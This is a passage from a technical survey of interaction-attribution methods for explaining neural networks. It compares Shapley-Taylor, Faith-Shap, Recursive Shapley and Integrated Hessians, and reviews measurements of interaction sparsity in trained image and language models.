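Each member adds 1, and each pair of members subtracts p because the two may fail to cooperate. Tsai and colleagues argue that a good explanation should give each person a score near 1 and each pair a score near −p. At k = 1, the Shapley value of each person is 0.5 for p = 0.1 and 0 for p = 0.2. The table gives the scores at k = 2. Tsai and colleagues did not include n-Shapley values, so the n-Shapley row comes from the definition.

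| Measure | Each person, p = 0.1 | Each pair, p = 0.1 | Each person, p = 0.2 | Each pair, p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faith-Shap | 0.95 | −0.091 | 0.95 | −0.191 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |
| n-Shapley values | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Banzhaf interaction index | 0.51 | −0.113 | 0.009 | −0.213 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | 1.08 | −0.113 | 1.08 | −0.213 |

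With p = 0.2, the eleven people have 55 pairs and lose 11 units to poor cooperation, which cancels everything they earn. Shapley-Taylor then gives every person and every pair a score of 0, because a person alone earns 0 and completeness leaves nothing for the pairs. A team of five earns 3, but Shapley-Taylor's scores predict 0, while Faith-Shap's predict 2.86.

The Shapley-Taylor scores at k = 2 do not reflect the function's behavior on groups of more than one feature but fewer than all of them, as was also the case for the majority function and the AND of four features. This supports the claim by Tsai and colleagues that the index can be arbitrarily wrong about such groups.

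The example also suits Faith-Shap well. Without the rule that a person alone earns nothing, the payoff would be 2-additive, and Shapley-Taylor, Faith-Shap and n-Shapley values would all give single scores of 1 and pair scores of −p. The test therefore measures how much eleven exceptional outputs out of 2,048 change the scores. They shift Faith-Shap's single scores by only 1/22 and its pair scores by only 1/110. Shapley-Taylor's single scores come directly from those eleven outputs, so they measure something different, and 0 is the correct value for what a person achieves alone.

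The exception for people who work alone has a large effect on the Möbius coefficients of larger groups. Every group of three gets −3, and the full group gets −11. Tsai and colleagues later cite this payoff as a function with no interactions among more than two players, which is true only without the exception.

In a second example, each of eleven family members can add a wind turbine to the family business. The first turbine is free because the family already owns it, and each one built after that is cheaper than the one before. One would expect positive interactions, and Faith-Shap gives each pair 0.07. Shapley-Taylor gives −0.29 and the Shapley interaction index gives −0.12, because the free first turbine makes a single member look unusually productive. The n-Shapley pair score is also negative because it equals the Shapley interaction index.

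### Old objections to the new measures

Dhamdhere and colleagues had used two functions to criticise the Shapley interaction index, and Faith-Shap does no better on either when there are three features. For the majority function of three features, Faith-Shap at k = 2 gives each pair 0 and each single feature 1/3. It gives equal weight to a pair's effect with the third feature absent and with it present, so the two effects cancel, as they do in the Shapley interaction index. A model that adds 1/3 for each feature present would have the same explanation.

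These scores are still the best fit. They predict 1/3 with one visible feature and 2/3 with two, when the correct outputs are 0 and 1, for a weighted error of 2/9. Shapley-Taylor assigns 0 to each single feature and 1/3 to each pair, for a weighted error of 4/9. Its scores are less faithful, but they show that no feature has any effect alone, which the best-fitting scores obscure.

The other function is x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c · x₁x₂x₃. Faith-Shap gives each single feature 1 − c/6 and each pair c/2. These equal the n-Shapley values, so the objection to negative main effects applies to both measures. The two measures agree at k = 2 for every function of three features and first differ with four features.

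The objection about inflated scores applies only partly to Faith-Shap. In an AND of n features, its pair scores at k = 2 add up to 3(n − 1)/(n + 1), which never exceeds 3. For 20 features, the pair scores add up to 2.71 and the single scores to −1.71. The n-Shapley values for the same 20-feature function add up to 10 for pairs and −9 for singles. Both sets of scores are complete, but their pair scores alone give very different impressions of how strong the interactions are.

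Faith-Shap has a clear advantage on the three functions of four features that Shapley-Taylor could not tell apart at k = 2.

| Features needed for an output of 1 | Shapley-Taylor, single / pair | n-Shapley values, single / pair | Faith-Shap, single / pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 4 (majority) | 0 / 1/6 | 1/4 / 0 | 2/5 / −1/10 |
| 3 of 4 | 0 / 1/6 | 1/4 / 0 | 1/10 / 1/10 |
| 4 of 4 (AND) | 0 / 1/6 | −1/4 / 1/3 | −1/5 / 3/10 |

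Faith-Shap distinguishes all three functions. Its pair score is negative when any two features are enough, because further features then add nothing, and it rises as the function requires more features. n-Shapley values distinguish only the AND from the other two, because their pair scores are the same as those of the Shapley interaction index.

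## A common account of where larger interactions go, 2023

Shapley-Taylor, Faith-Shap and n-Shapley values give the same scores for any model without interactions larger than the size limit. They differ only in how they divide larger interactions among the groups within that limit. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) built a general framework around this difference in *A Unifying Framework to the Analysis of Interaction Methods using Synergy Functions*, the ICML version of their preprint *Distributing Synergy Functions*. They describe each measure by the rule that determines how much of each interaction every group receives. The framework also covers Integrated Gradients and Integrated Hessians because it allows features to take continuous values, not only to be present or masked.

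### Synergy functions

In this framework, an interaction measure of order k takes a model F, an input x and a baseline x′, and returns one number for every group of at most k features, including the empty group. A measure may be undefined for some models. For example, Integrated Gradients has no value for max(x₁, x₂) with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1), because the straight line between them runs along the kink, where the gradient is undefined. The scores must depend only on the function that the network computes, so the framework excludes Neural Interaction Detection, which uses the network's weights.

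Let x_S be the input in which the features in S keep their values and all others are at the baseline. The synergy function of a group S is

Φ_S(x) = the sum, over all groups L inside S, of (−1)^(|S| − |L|) · F(x_L).

For one fixed input this is the Möbius coefficient of S. But x can now vary, so each group has a function instead of a number. Take the model

F(x) = 5 + 2x₁² + 3x₂ + 4x₁x₂²

with a baseline of zeros. The synergy function of the empty group is the constant 5. Varying only feature 1 and subtracting 5 leaves 2x₁², and doing the same for feature 2 leaves 3x₂. The remaining part, 4x₁x₂², is the synergy function of the pair.

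A pure interaction of a group of features S is a function that depends on every feature in S and on no others, and is 0 whenever any feature in S is at its baseline. For example, the product x₁x₂x₃x₄ is a pure interaction of four features if the baseline is zero. For an input of ones, it has the same output as the four-feature AND on every masking. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that every model can be written in exactly one way as a sum of pure interactions of different groups, and that these pure interactions are the model's synergy functions.

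They also distinguish two meanings of "interaction". The marginal interaction of a group excludes the effects of smaller groups within it, while the total interaction includes them. The framework deals with marginal interactions, whereas Archipelago's phrase scores measure total interactions.

### Four conditions for a unique measure

At k = n, where every group has its own score, four conditions leave only one possible measure:

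- Completeness: the scores of all non-empty groups add up to F(x) − F(x′).
- Null feature: if the model does not depend on feature i, every group that contains i scores 0.
- Linearity for zero scores: if S scores 0 for a model G, adding G to another model does not change the score of S.
- Baseline test: if the output stays constant when only the features in S vary and all others are at the baseline, S scores 0.

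The proof starts with small groups and works up. For feature 1, let G be the model F with all other features fixed at the baseline. F − G is 0 whenever those other features are at the baseline, so feature 1 scores 0 for F − G by the baseline test. By the third condition, it therefore has the same score for F as for G. Only feature 1 affects G, so every other group scores 0 for G, and completeness gives feature 1 the whole change, F(x_{1}) − F(x′).

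When every feature except 1 and 2 is fixed at the baseline, only feature 1, feature 2 and the pair can have non-zero scores. The single scores are already known, so completeness leaves one possible value for the pair, F(x_{1,2}) − F(x_{1}) − F(x_{2}) + F(x′). Repeating this step for groups of three, four and more gives the synergy function of every group.

Most of the result comes from the baseline test. In the four-feature AND, any two features interact when the other two are present, but the test evaluates a pair only with the others absent, so it gives the pair 0. This is reasonable at k = n, because the effect has its own entry, under the group of four. At a lower limit there is no such entry, and the theorem does not determine a measure.

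### Dividing a pure interaction

For lower limits, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use linearity in full. A model is the sum of its synergy functions, so under a linear measure the score of a group is the sum of its scores for each of them. Knowing how the measure divides every pure interaction is therefore enough to know all its scores. The familiar conditions become constraints on this division:

| Condition | Constraint on dividing a pure interaction of T |
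|---|---|
| Completeness | The shares add up to 1 |
| Null feature | Only groups inside T receive a share |
| Symmetry, for masked outputs | Groups of the same size inside T receive equal shares |
| Baseline test for limit k | If T has at most k members, smaller groups inside T receive nothing |
| Interaction distribution | Smaller groups inside T receive nothing unless they have exactly k members |

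For Shapley-Taylor, these constraints give the rule derived earlier from its axioms. T keeps its whole interaction if it has at most k members. Otherwise, the interaction is split equally among the groups of exactly k features inside T, so each receives 1 / C(|T|, k) of it.

A measure of this kind is top-distributing, meaning that it sends every interaction larger than k to groups of exactly k features.

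Recursive Shapley divides interactions differently. It extends to any k the scheme that Dhamdhere and colleagues had mentioned, in which one applies the Shapley value twice. The first application gives each feature in T the function Φ_T / |T|. This is again a pure interaction of T, so each further application divides it by |T| once more. After k applications, every sequence of k features from T, with repetitions allowed, has a share of 1 / |T|^k. The score of S collects the sequences that contain every member of S and no other feature:

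share of S = N / |T|^k for every group S inside T, where N is the number of such sequences.

At k = 2, only the sequence (1, 1) belongs to feature 1 alone, while (1, 2) and (2, 1) both belong to the pair of features 1 and 2. In the AND of four features, each single feature therefore scores 1/16 and each pair scores 2/16.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that Recursive Shapley is the only linear measure with this sharing rule. But every linear measure is uniquely determined by its own sharing rule, so the theorem doesn't establish which axiom would single out this division, a question Dhamdhere and colleagues had left open.

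Recursive Shapley also fails the baseline test. At k = 2 it splits the pure pair x₁x₂ into 1/4 for each feature and 1/2 for the pair, although neither feature has any effect alone. The single features together receive 1/|T| of an interaction among |T| features, which is half for a pair and a twentieth for twenty features. The distortion is greatest for pairs, which an explanation at k = 2 could report exactly.

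Raising the limit to k = 4 does not solve the problem. The AND then has its own entry, but Recursive Shapley gives that entry 24/256 of the output, or about 9%. Groups of three receive 56% in total and pairs 33%. The augmented version first assigns every interaction of at most k features to its own group, then applies the recursion only to larger ones. It satisfies the baseline test and gives the AND its full score at k = 4.

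### All measures on the four-feature AND

The next table compares the measures at k = 2, with a pure pair in the last column.

| Measure | AND, each single | AND, each pair | AND, sum of scores | Pure pair x₁x₂, each single / pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 1/4 | 1/3 | 3 | 1/2 / 1 |
| Banzhaf interaction index | 1/8 | 1/4 | 2 | 1/2 / 1 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/6 | 1 | 0 / 1 |
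| n-Shapley values | −1/4 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 / 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/5 | 3/10 | 1 | 0 / 1 |
| Faith-Banzhaf, without its empty-group score of 3/16 | −1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 / 1 |
| Recursive Shapley | 1/16 | 1/8 | 1 | 1/4 / 1/2 |
| Augmented Recursive Shapley | 1/16 | 1/8 | 1 | 0 / 1 |
| Integrated Hessians, on x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 1/16 | 1/8 | 1 | 1/4 / 1/2 |

Completeness allows negative shares and shares above 1, as long as they add up to 1. For example, Faith-Shap gives a total of −4/5 of the AND to the single features and 9/5 to the pairs. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn don't list sharing rules for Faith-Shap or n-Shapley values, but both measures are linear, so each has a sharing rule. Neither is top-distributing, because both give part of the interaction to single features.

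Recursive Shapley's shares are never negative, which makes them easier to read as portions of an effect, but they are less suited to predicting masked outputs. When s of the four features are visible, the method's scores for the AND predict an output of (s/4)². This gives 1/16, 1/4 and 9/16 for s = 1, 2 and 3, where the correct output is 0. The weighted error, computed the same way as for Faith-Shap, is 0.367, compared with 0.271 for Shapley-Taylor and 0.138 for Faith-Shap.

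### Monomials and Integrated Gradients

Measures based on masked outputs treat all features in a pure interaction alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider this too crude for continuous inputs. Their example is x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ with a baseline of zeros and both features equal to 2. The Shapley value gives each feature half of the output, 2¹⁰¹, while Integrated Gradients gives 100/101 of it to feature 1 and 1/101 to feature 2.

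These fractions come from the exponents. A monomial is a product of powers, such as x₁²x₂x₃, and with a baseline of zeros it is a pure interaction of the features in it. (For other baselines, the distances x_i − x′_i replace the x_i.) Suppose feature i has exponent m_i and all exponents add up to M. At the fraction t of the way from the baseline to the input, the slope with respect to feature i is m_i · t^(M − 1) times the full output, divided by x_i. Integrated Gradients multiplies the slope by x_i and integrates over t from 0 to 1, which leaves the share

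m_i / M.

Whether this division is better depends on the question. At the input (1, 1), x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ and x₁x₂ have the same output on every masking, and removing either feature removes the whole output. Equal shares are therefore correct for someone who wants to know what happens when a feature is missing. Integrated Gradients instead measures how much each feature contributes to the change in output as all the features grow together from the baseline.

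A measure's scores for monomials determine its scores for other models if the measure meets two conditions. It must be linear, and as Taylor approximations around the baseline, which are finite sums of monomials, approach a model, their scores must approach the model's scores. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove their theorem for analytic functions, a class of very smooth functions that includes networks with sigmoid units but not ReLU networks. One can approximate a ReLU network by replacing the ReLU with the softplus.

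Their proof assumes that the Taylor series converges over the whole range of inputs, which is not true of every analytic function. The sigmoid's series around 0 converges only within a distance of π. For a softplus with a sharpness of 10, which Janizek and colleagues use in an illustration, the series converges only within about 0.31. Beyond that distance, the Taylor approximations diverge, and the scores of those approximations can diverge too.

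A slightly stronger condition avoids this gap by replacing the Taylor approximations with any sequence of polynomials whose values and derivatives approach those of the model. Such a sequence exists for every smooth function on a bounded range. Integrated Gradients and Integrated Hessians satisfy this condition because they use only first and second derivatives. The conclusion therefore holds for both methods, although the published proof does not establish it.

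### Repairing Integrated Hessians

Integrated Hessians applies Integrated Gradients twice, so on a monomial it multiplies two Integrated Gradients shares. If m_i is the exponent of feature i and M is the sum of the exponents, the main effect of feature i is (m_i / M)² of the output, and the pair of features i and j receives 2 · m_i · m_j / M², counting both of its entries. For the pure product x₁x₂, each feature receives 1/4 and the pair receives 1/2, so half of the interaction is assigned to the main effects.

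Janizek and colleagues describe a feature's main effect as its attribution minus its interactions with all other features. For x₁x₂, Integrated Gradients gives feature 1 a score of 1/2, and subtracting 1/4 for its interaction with feature 2 leaves 1/4. This remainder is not an effect of feature 1 alone, because changing feature 1 does not change the output while feature 2 is at the baseline.

Augmented Integrated Hessians corrects this in two steps. It first computes the synergy functions of all single features and pairs directly from masked outputs and assigns each to its own group. It then subtracts these functions from the model and applies Integrated Hessians to the remainder. For x₁x₂ the remainder is zero, so the pair receives the whole output and the single features receive 0. For x₁x₂x₃x₄ the synergy functions computed in the first step are all zero, so the scores remain 1/16 and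 1/8.

The correction also solves the problem with ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 0.5), where Integrated Hessians found almost no interaction because the unit never activates on the straight line. The first step uses the masked outputs, so it gives feature 1 a score of 0.5 and the pair −0.5. This step requires the output at the baseline, with each single feature present, and with each pair present, which adds 5,051 evaluations for 100 features. The correction can still miss an interaction among three or more features that does not appear on the line.

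### Sum of Powers

Sum of Powers is a new measure that combines the exponents of Integrated Gradients with the top-distributing rule of Shapley-Taylor. If a monomial contains at most k features, their group receives all of it. If it contains r features and r is larger than k, each group S of exactly k of them receives the share

(the sum of the exponents in S) / (M · C(r − 1, k − 1)).

For y₁²y₂y₃ at k = 2, with the input at 1 and the baseline at 0, Integrated Gradients gives the features 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, in proportion to their exponents. Each feature's share is then split equally between the two pairs that contain it. The pairs (1, 2) and (1, 3) therefore each receive 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8, and the pair (2, 3) receives 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4. Shapley-Taylor gives each pair 1/3, because on masked inputs this function is the same as an AND of three features.

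| Measure at k = 2, on y₁²y₂y₃ | Feature 1 | Features 2 and 3, each | Pairs {1, 2} and {1, 3}, each | Pair {2, 3} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Sum of Powers | 0 | 0 | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| Recursive Shapley | 1/9 | 1/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 |
| Integrated Hessians | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/8 |

The augmented versions of the last two measures give the same numbers here because the function has no interaction of fewer than three features. On x₁x₂x₃x₄, where all exponents are equal, Sum of Powers agrees with Shapley-Taylor and gives each pair 1/6.

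The drawback of the extra detail is that the scores depend on how an input is expressed, even when this has no effect on the prediction. Suppose y₁ is the side of a square room and a second model takes the floor area, y₁², as its input. Both models make the same predictions, but in the second all three exponents are 1, so Sum of Powers gives each pair 1/3. Scores from masked outputs do not change, as long as the baseline describes the same room.

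### A baseline that means "absent"

The baseline test makes sense only if a feature at its baseline value counts as absent. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn acknowledge that some models may have no such baseline, and they consider this family of measures ill-suited to those models. The first baseline proposed for images was a black picture. With this baseline, every pure interaction that contains a black pixel is 0, so the black strokes of a letter on white paper receive no credit, alone or in groups.

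The decomposition is also unique only for a given baseline. The product x₁x₂ is a pure interaction when the baseline is (0, 0), but when the baseline is (1, 0), it splits into x₂, which is an effect of the second feature alone, and the interaction (x₁ − 1)x₂.

In *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, Gevaert and Saeys (2024) define an explanation method by three choices: how to remove features, which behaviour to explain (such as a single output or the error on a dataset), and how to weight the results when combining them into scores. Features can be removed, for example, by setting them to a fixed baseline, averaging over the data, or retraining the model without them. Gevaert and Saeys prove that every valid way of splitting a function into additive parts corresponds to some way of removing features.

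The result for x₁x₂ depends considerably on how we mask features. Suppose the two features are independent, each has an average of 1/2, and the input is (1, 1). If we replace masked features with values drawn from the data and average the outputs, the output is 1/4 with both features masked, 1/2 with one masked, and 1 with neither masked. Each single feature then has an effect of 1/4, and so does the pair. With this masking, the main effects of a product are genuine, so the criticism of Integrated Hessians applies only relative to its own baseline of zeros.

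Gevaert and Saeys don't mention synergy functions in their review of earlier unifying theories. Their framework allows a broader range of removal methods and includes higher-order measures such as Shapley-Taylor. But its scores are weighted sums of outputs for groups of features, so it has no counterpart to the results on monomials.

### Whether one measure is best

Earlier researchers looked for a single measure. Dhamdhere and colleagues wanted to use axioms to identify the best explanation of order k, and Tsai and colleagues present Faith-Shap as "a natural generalization of the Shapley value to interactions". Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that a best measure exists. They list sixteen further conditions from the literature and note that no method satisfies every condition and that different combinations lead to different measures. They recommend a top-distributing measure for finding strong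 interactions of exactly k features, and a recursive one for emphasising interactions of all sizes up to k.

The Shapley value supports their view because it has several equivalent descriptions that lead to different measures at k = 2. Describing it as an average over orderings leads to Shapley-Taylor, describing it as a best fit leads to Faith-Shap, and describing it as a repeatable step leads to Recursive Shapley. All three measures equal the Shapley value at k = 1, so agreement with it is no reason to prefer one over the others.

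Tsai and colleagues' argument from faithfulness is stronger. The Shapley value also satisfies the interaction distribution axiom, but only trivially, because at k = 1 there are no smaller non-empty groups to exclude. Faithfulness is a substantial property of the Shapley value, which favours Faith-Shap as its extension, though not for every purpose.

Uniqueness theorems settle less than they appear to for another reason: the axioms determine the scores for a given value function, but researchers can build different value functions from the same model. Gevaert and Saeys note that methods can satisfy the same axioms and still contradict each other, even when those axioms supposedly define a single method. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions and ask researchers to report the value function and the baseline along with the scores. They cite a comparison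 of six single-feature methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

Choosing a measure by its purpose requires evidence of how well each one serves it. The preprint by Lundstrom and Razaviyayn contains proofs and worked formulas for augmented Integrated Hessians and Sum of Powers, but no experiments on trained networks.

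## How large the interactions in trained networks are, 2020–2026

A small limit on group size loses nothing if a network has no interactions among more than two or three features. Most measurements of how close real networks come to this are from a team led by Quanshi Zhang at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and they concern two quantities. The first is the interaction between a pair of features when m other features are present, which Zhang and colleagues defined in 2020. The second is the Möbius coefficient of a whole group of features, which is more directly relevant to the choice of k.

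### Pairs in small and large contexts

In *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* (2021), Deng, Ren and colleagues measured pair interactions in image classifiers such as AlexNet, VGG-16 and several ResNets. They divided each picture into a 16 × 16 grid of patches, giving 256 features, and filled masked patches with the average pixel value. For each pair and each context size m, they averaged the discrete derivative over contexts of exactly m other patches, took the absolute value, and then averaged over pairs and pictures.

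There are too many contexts to compute them all, so the researchers sampled 200 pairs of patches per picture and 100 contexts for each pair, at 13 values of m. They chose only patches that lie close together, because neighbours usually interact more strongly, so the curves describe only local pairs.

The interactions were usually strong when m was below 0.1n or above 0.9n, and weak around 0.5n. Two small networks for tabular data, one with 12 census features and the other with 10 features of television news clips, showed the same U-shaped curve. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a longer journal version, also reports it for vision transformers, networks that classify three-dimensional point clouds, and four language models that are small by 2026 standards, including BERT and DistilBERT.

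The U-shaped curve also appears early in training. In the 2021 paper, a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures, showed the curve throughout. The 2025 version reports that it is present by about the tenth pass through the training data and stays stable to the end.

### What m says about k

A pair's score at context size m combines the Möbius coefficients of many groups, so m is different from the size limit k. The pair's own coefficient has full weight at every m. The coefficient of a group containing the pair and q other features counts only in contexts that include all q, so its weight is the probability that m randomly chosen features include them all.

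The next table shows what follows for four functions of four features. Each output depends only on how many features are present.

| Output with 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 features present | Pair at m = 0 | Pair at m = 1 | Pair at m = 2 | Largest group with a non-zero coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 3, 6 (the sum of all pairs) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 0, 1, 2, 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 3 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
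| 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 (the AND) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

In the sum of all pairs, every pair interacts strongly when both other features are present, although no group larger than a pair has a coefficient. A high value at large m therefore isn't evidence of interactions among large groups. The function that outputs 0, 0, 1, 2 and 2 when zero to four features are present has absolute strengths of 1, 0 and 1. This is the same U-shape as in the trained networks, yet an explanation with k = 3 describes the function exactly. Weak interactions at intermediate m also don't show that groups of intermediate size have small coefficients.

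In a k-additive function, a pair's score is a polynomial in m of degree at most k − 2, so it is constant for k = 2 and lies on a straight line for k = 3. If a pair's scores at different m don't lie on a line, some group of four or more features must interact. The published curves can't be used for this test because they average absolute values over many pairs and images.

The curves also overstate how much large contexts contribute to a prediction. The output v(N) equals v(∅), plus the effect of each feature alone, plus the scores of all ordered pairs at every m, each multiplied by

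(n − 1 − m) / (n(n − 1)).

In the four-feature AND, each of the twelve ordered pairs scores 1 at m = 2 and has a weight of 1/12, so the weighted scores add up to the output of 1. With n = 256 patches, a score at m = 0.9n has about a ninth of the weight of a score at m = 0.1n.

### Why the middle of the curve is low

Deng and colleagues explain the dip by how networks learn. They split each update of the network's weights into parts that belong to the different pairs and values of m. A pair has C(n − 2, m) possible contexts at m, and this number is largest in the middle. If the updates for different contexts are unrelated and zero on average, they mostly cancel there. The resulting learning strength is proportional to

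(n − m − 1) / (n(n − 1)) · 1 / √C(n − 2, m).

For 256 patches, this formula gives a strength at middle values of m of about 10^−38 times the strength at m = 0, far too small to measure. Deng and colleagues therefore use a smaller n, arguing that a network's internal features are highly redundant, and the formula then matches the curves well. But they are free to choose this n, so the match is weaker evidence than it looks.

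Averaging can also produce a dip at middle values of m, even when those interactions are no harder to learn. Suppose a function assigned an unrelated random output to every masking. At m = 0 and m = n − 2, a pair has only one context, so its score is a single discrete derivative. In between, the score is an average over many derivatives with different signs. With 100 sampled contexts, it would typically be a tenth as large as at the ends, even though the individual derivatives would be just as strong.

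The curves for real networks stay high up to about 0.1n, where the number of contexts is already enormous, so derivatives in different small contexts must resemble one another rather than vary randomly. Averaging the absolute values of the derivatives would show whether pairs in half-masked pictures interact weakly, or strongly but with a sign that differs between contexts.

The tasks don't require the U-shape. Deng and colleagues trained networks with an added penalty for classifying by interactions in a chosen range of m. When the penalty covered m above 0.7n, AlexNet reached 87.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 88.5% after normal training, and 58.7% on the larger Tiny-ImageNet dataset, compared with 56.0%.

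Context size affected robustness much more than ordinary accuracy. When a five-layer census network was attacked with small input changes designed to cause errors, its accuracy was 38.2% after normal training, 42.4% after training that favoured small contexts and 7.3% after training that favoured large ones. A developer can shift interactions towards small contexts with little loss of accuracy, though none of these training penalties directly limits group size.

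### How many coefficients are large

In *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2021) computed the Möbius coefficients of text classifiers trained on film reviews and on grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, image classifiers for handwritten digits and faces, and small networks for tabular data. Most coefficients were close to zero, and 10 to 100 coefficients were usually enough to approximate a network's outputs over all maskings of an input.

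Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, counted a coefficient as salient if it exceeded 5% of the largest one. They found about 20 to 80 salient coefficients per input in image, point-cloud and tabular networks. *Bayesian Neural Networks Avoid Encoding Complex and Perturbation-Sensitive Concepts* (2023) reports similar sparsity in several other networks for text, images and tabular data.

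Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, applied the 5% threshold to three language models. They took 1,000 sentences from SQuAD and chose ten words in each as features, so every sentence had 1,024 possible groups. The table gives the average number of coefficients above the threshold, next to the upper bound from their theory.

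| Model | Coefficients above the threshold | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 28.7 | 197.8 |
| LLaMA-7B | 50.5 | 293.2 |
| Aquila-7B | 30.1 | 184.2 |

The number of strong coefficients varies widely between sentences. For OPT-1.3B the standard deviation is 52.4, larger than the average, so some sentences must have far more than 29.

A small number of coefficients doesn't mean that the groups are small. The four-feature AND has only one non-zero coefficient, while a 2-additive function of ten features can have 55. A function with thirty or fifty strong coefficients could involve large groups or only small ones.

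Ren, Gao and colleagues also plotted the strength of the coefficients by group size, which is the most direct evidence for a small k. In all three language models, the coefficients of large groups were usually close to zero. Large groups can still matter together because there are many more of them. Ten words form 45 pairs but 252 groups of five. If each group of five were a tenth as strong as a pair, together they would be as strong as about 25 pairs. The total strength at each size would therefore be a better guide to the loss at a given k than the strength of a typical group.

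The test also can't detect a separate interaction among more than ten words, a restriction that sparse search methods such as SPEX avoid.

The interactions depend partly on the particular network as well as the task. Ren, Li and colleagues trained pairs of five-layer networks on the same data from different starting weights and compared their coefficients. Their similarity score is 1 for identical coefficients and 0 when no group has a non-zero coefficient in both networks. The score was 0.37 for television news, 0.25 for census data and 0.38 for data on bicycle rentals. Adversarial training, in which a network also learns from inputs altered to mislead it, raised the scores to 0.50, 0.47 and 0.63 and made the coefficients sparser.

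### Can the sparsity proof justify a small k?

Ren, Gao and colleagues prove that strong coefficients are rare under three conditions, with all outputs measured relative to the fully masked input:

- No group of more than M features has a non-zero coefficient.
- The average output over all maskings with m visible features never falls as m rises.
- The average output with m′ visible features is at least (m′/m)^p times the average with m visible features, for every m′ up to m and some constant p.

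The second and third conditions keep the average output from changing too abruptly as features disappear. In the three language models, p was usually between 0.9 and 1.5. The proof limits the sum of all coefficients for a given group size to roughly n raised to a power close to p. It then divides this limit by the threshold for a strong coefficient, and by the share that remains after positive and negative coefficients cancel, to get an upper bound on the number of strong groups. For larger groups, this bound is usually far below the total number of groups, which grows with a higher power of n.

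The first condition resembles a size limit, but it doesn't justify a small k. Concluding from the proof that k = 2 is enough would require setting M = 2, which already assumes that no larger interactions exist. Ren, Gao and colleagues set M = 9 in their test with ten words. This excludes only the group of all ten words, out of 1,024 groups, and allows strong coefficients for groups of up to nine words.

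They defend the first condition using an AND among 100 features. Masking any one feature would switch it off, so they consider it an over-fitted pattern that networks rarely learn. The argument is reasonable for groups of 100, but it is no reason to expect weak interactions among four features, such as the words "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" in the prompt that Qin and colleagues tested.

The third condition excludes some large interactions. The AND of four features violates it for every p, because its average output is 0 with three visible features and 1 with four. But the condition constrains only averages, and interactions of opposite sign can cancel in an average. If one group of four has a coefficient of 1 and another has −1, the average output at every m is the same as if neither interaction existed. The upper bound is weakest here, because little remains after the cancellation.

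The second condition held for 85% to 90% of the sentences. The proof does not cover the others, which had more strong coefficients (about 43 to 80 on average, compared with 29 to 51) but were still sparse.

Ren, Gao and colleagues list several kinds of function that are not sparse. One is an OR, such as a rule that recognises sky if any of several patches is blue. For four patches, the OR has 15 non-zero Möbius coefficients: 1 for each single patch and each group of three, and −1 for each pair and the group of four. The rule is simple, but it needs many coefficients because each one stands for an AND. This is why the variant that Qin and colleagues used adds switches for "at least one of these words".

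Random noise in a network's output can also produce large interaction coefficients. The coefficient of a group with s members adds and subtracts 2^s outputs, so their errors accumulate. For a group of ten words, if the errors are independent, the coefficient's error is 32 times that of a single output. Small irregularities in a network can therefore look like interactions among many features.

### How the filling changes the size of an interaction

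The size of an interaction also depends on how the method fills in hidden features. It can use a fixed baseline, average over values from all the data (marginal filling), or average over only the values that fit the visible features (conditional filling). *HyperSHAP* (Wever, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 result by Fumagalli and others that the distribution of the data influences explanations least with a fixed baseline, more with marginal filling, and most with conditional filling.

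The four-feature AND shows how large the difference can be. Suppose all four features are on in the input, and each is on in half of the data. The table gives the Möbius coefficients for three kinds of filling and two kinds of data, one where the features are independent and one where all four are always equal.

| Filling | Data | Each single | Each pair | Each group of three | Group of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
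| Baseline of zeros | either | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Marginal | independent | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| Marginal | always equal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Conditional | always equal | 1/2 | −1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 |

For the same model, the measured size of an interaction depends on how missing features are filled in and on the data. With a baseline of zeros, the whole output comes from the interaction among four features, so k = 2 misses it. With marginal filling and independent features, single features and pairs account for two thirds of the change in output, and the group of four accounts for a fifteenth. If each feature is on in 90% of the data, single features alone account for 85%, and an explanation with k = 1 looks nearly complete.

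When the features are always equal, conditional filling makes the AND look like an OR. If one visible feature is on, the others must be on too, so the output is 1 as soon as any feature is visible. The interactions therefore have the alternating signs of an OR.

Oh gives an example in which an OR of two features that are both on gets the same score as an AND of two features with one of them off. With marginal filling and independent features that are each on half the time, the pair scores −1/4 in both cases. With a baseline of zeros, it scores −1 for the OR and 0 for the AND.

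The values used to fill in for removed features also affect the evidence for sparsity. Ren, Li and colleagues started from each feature's average value and searched for baselines that made the coefficients sparser, moving each value by at most a tenth of a standard deviation. On 20 inputs from the television news data, even these small shifts usually reduced the number of strong coefficients, so part of the sparsity comes from the search and not from the network.

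### Errors at k = 1, 2 and 3

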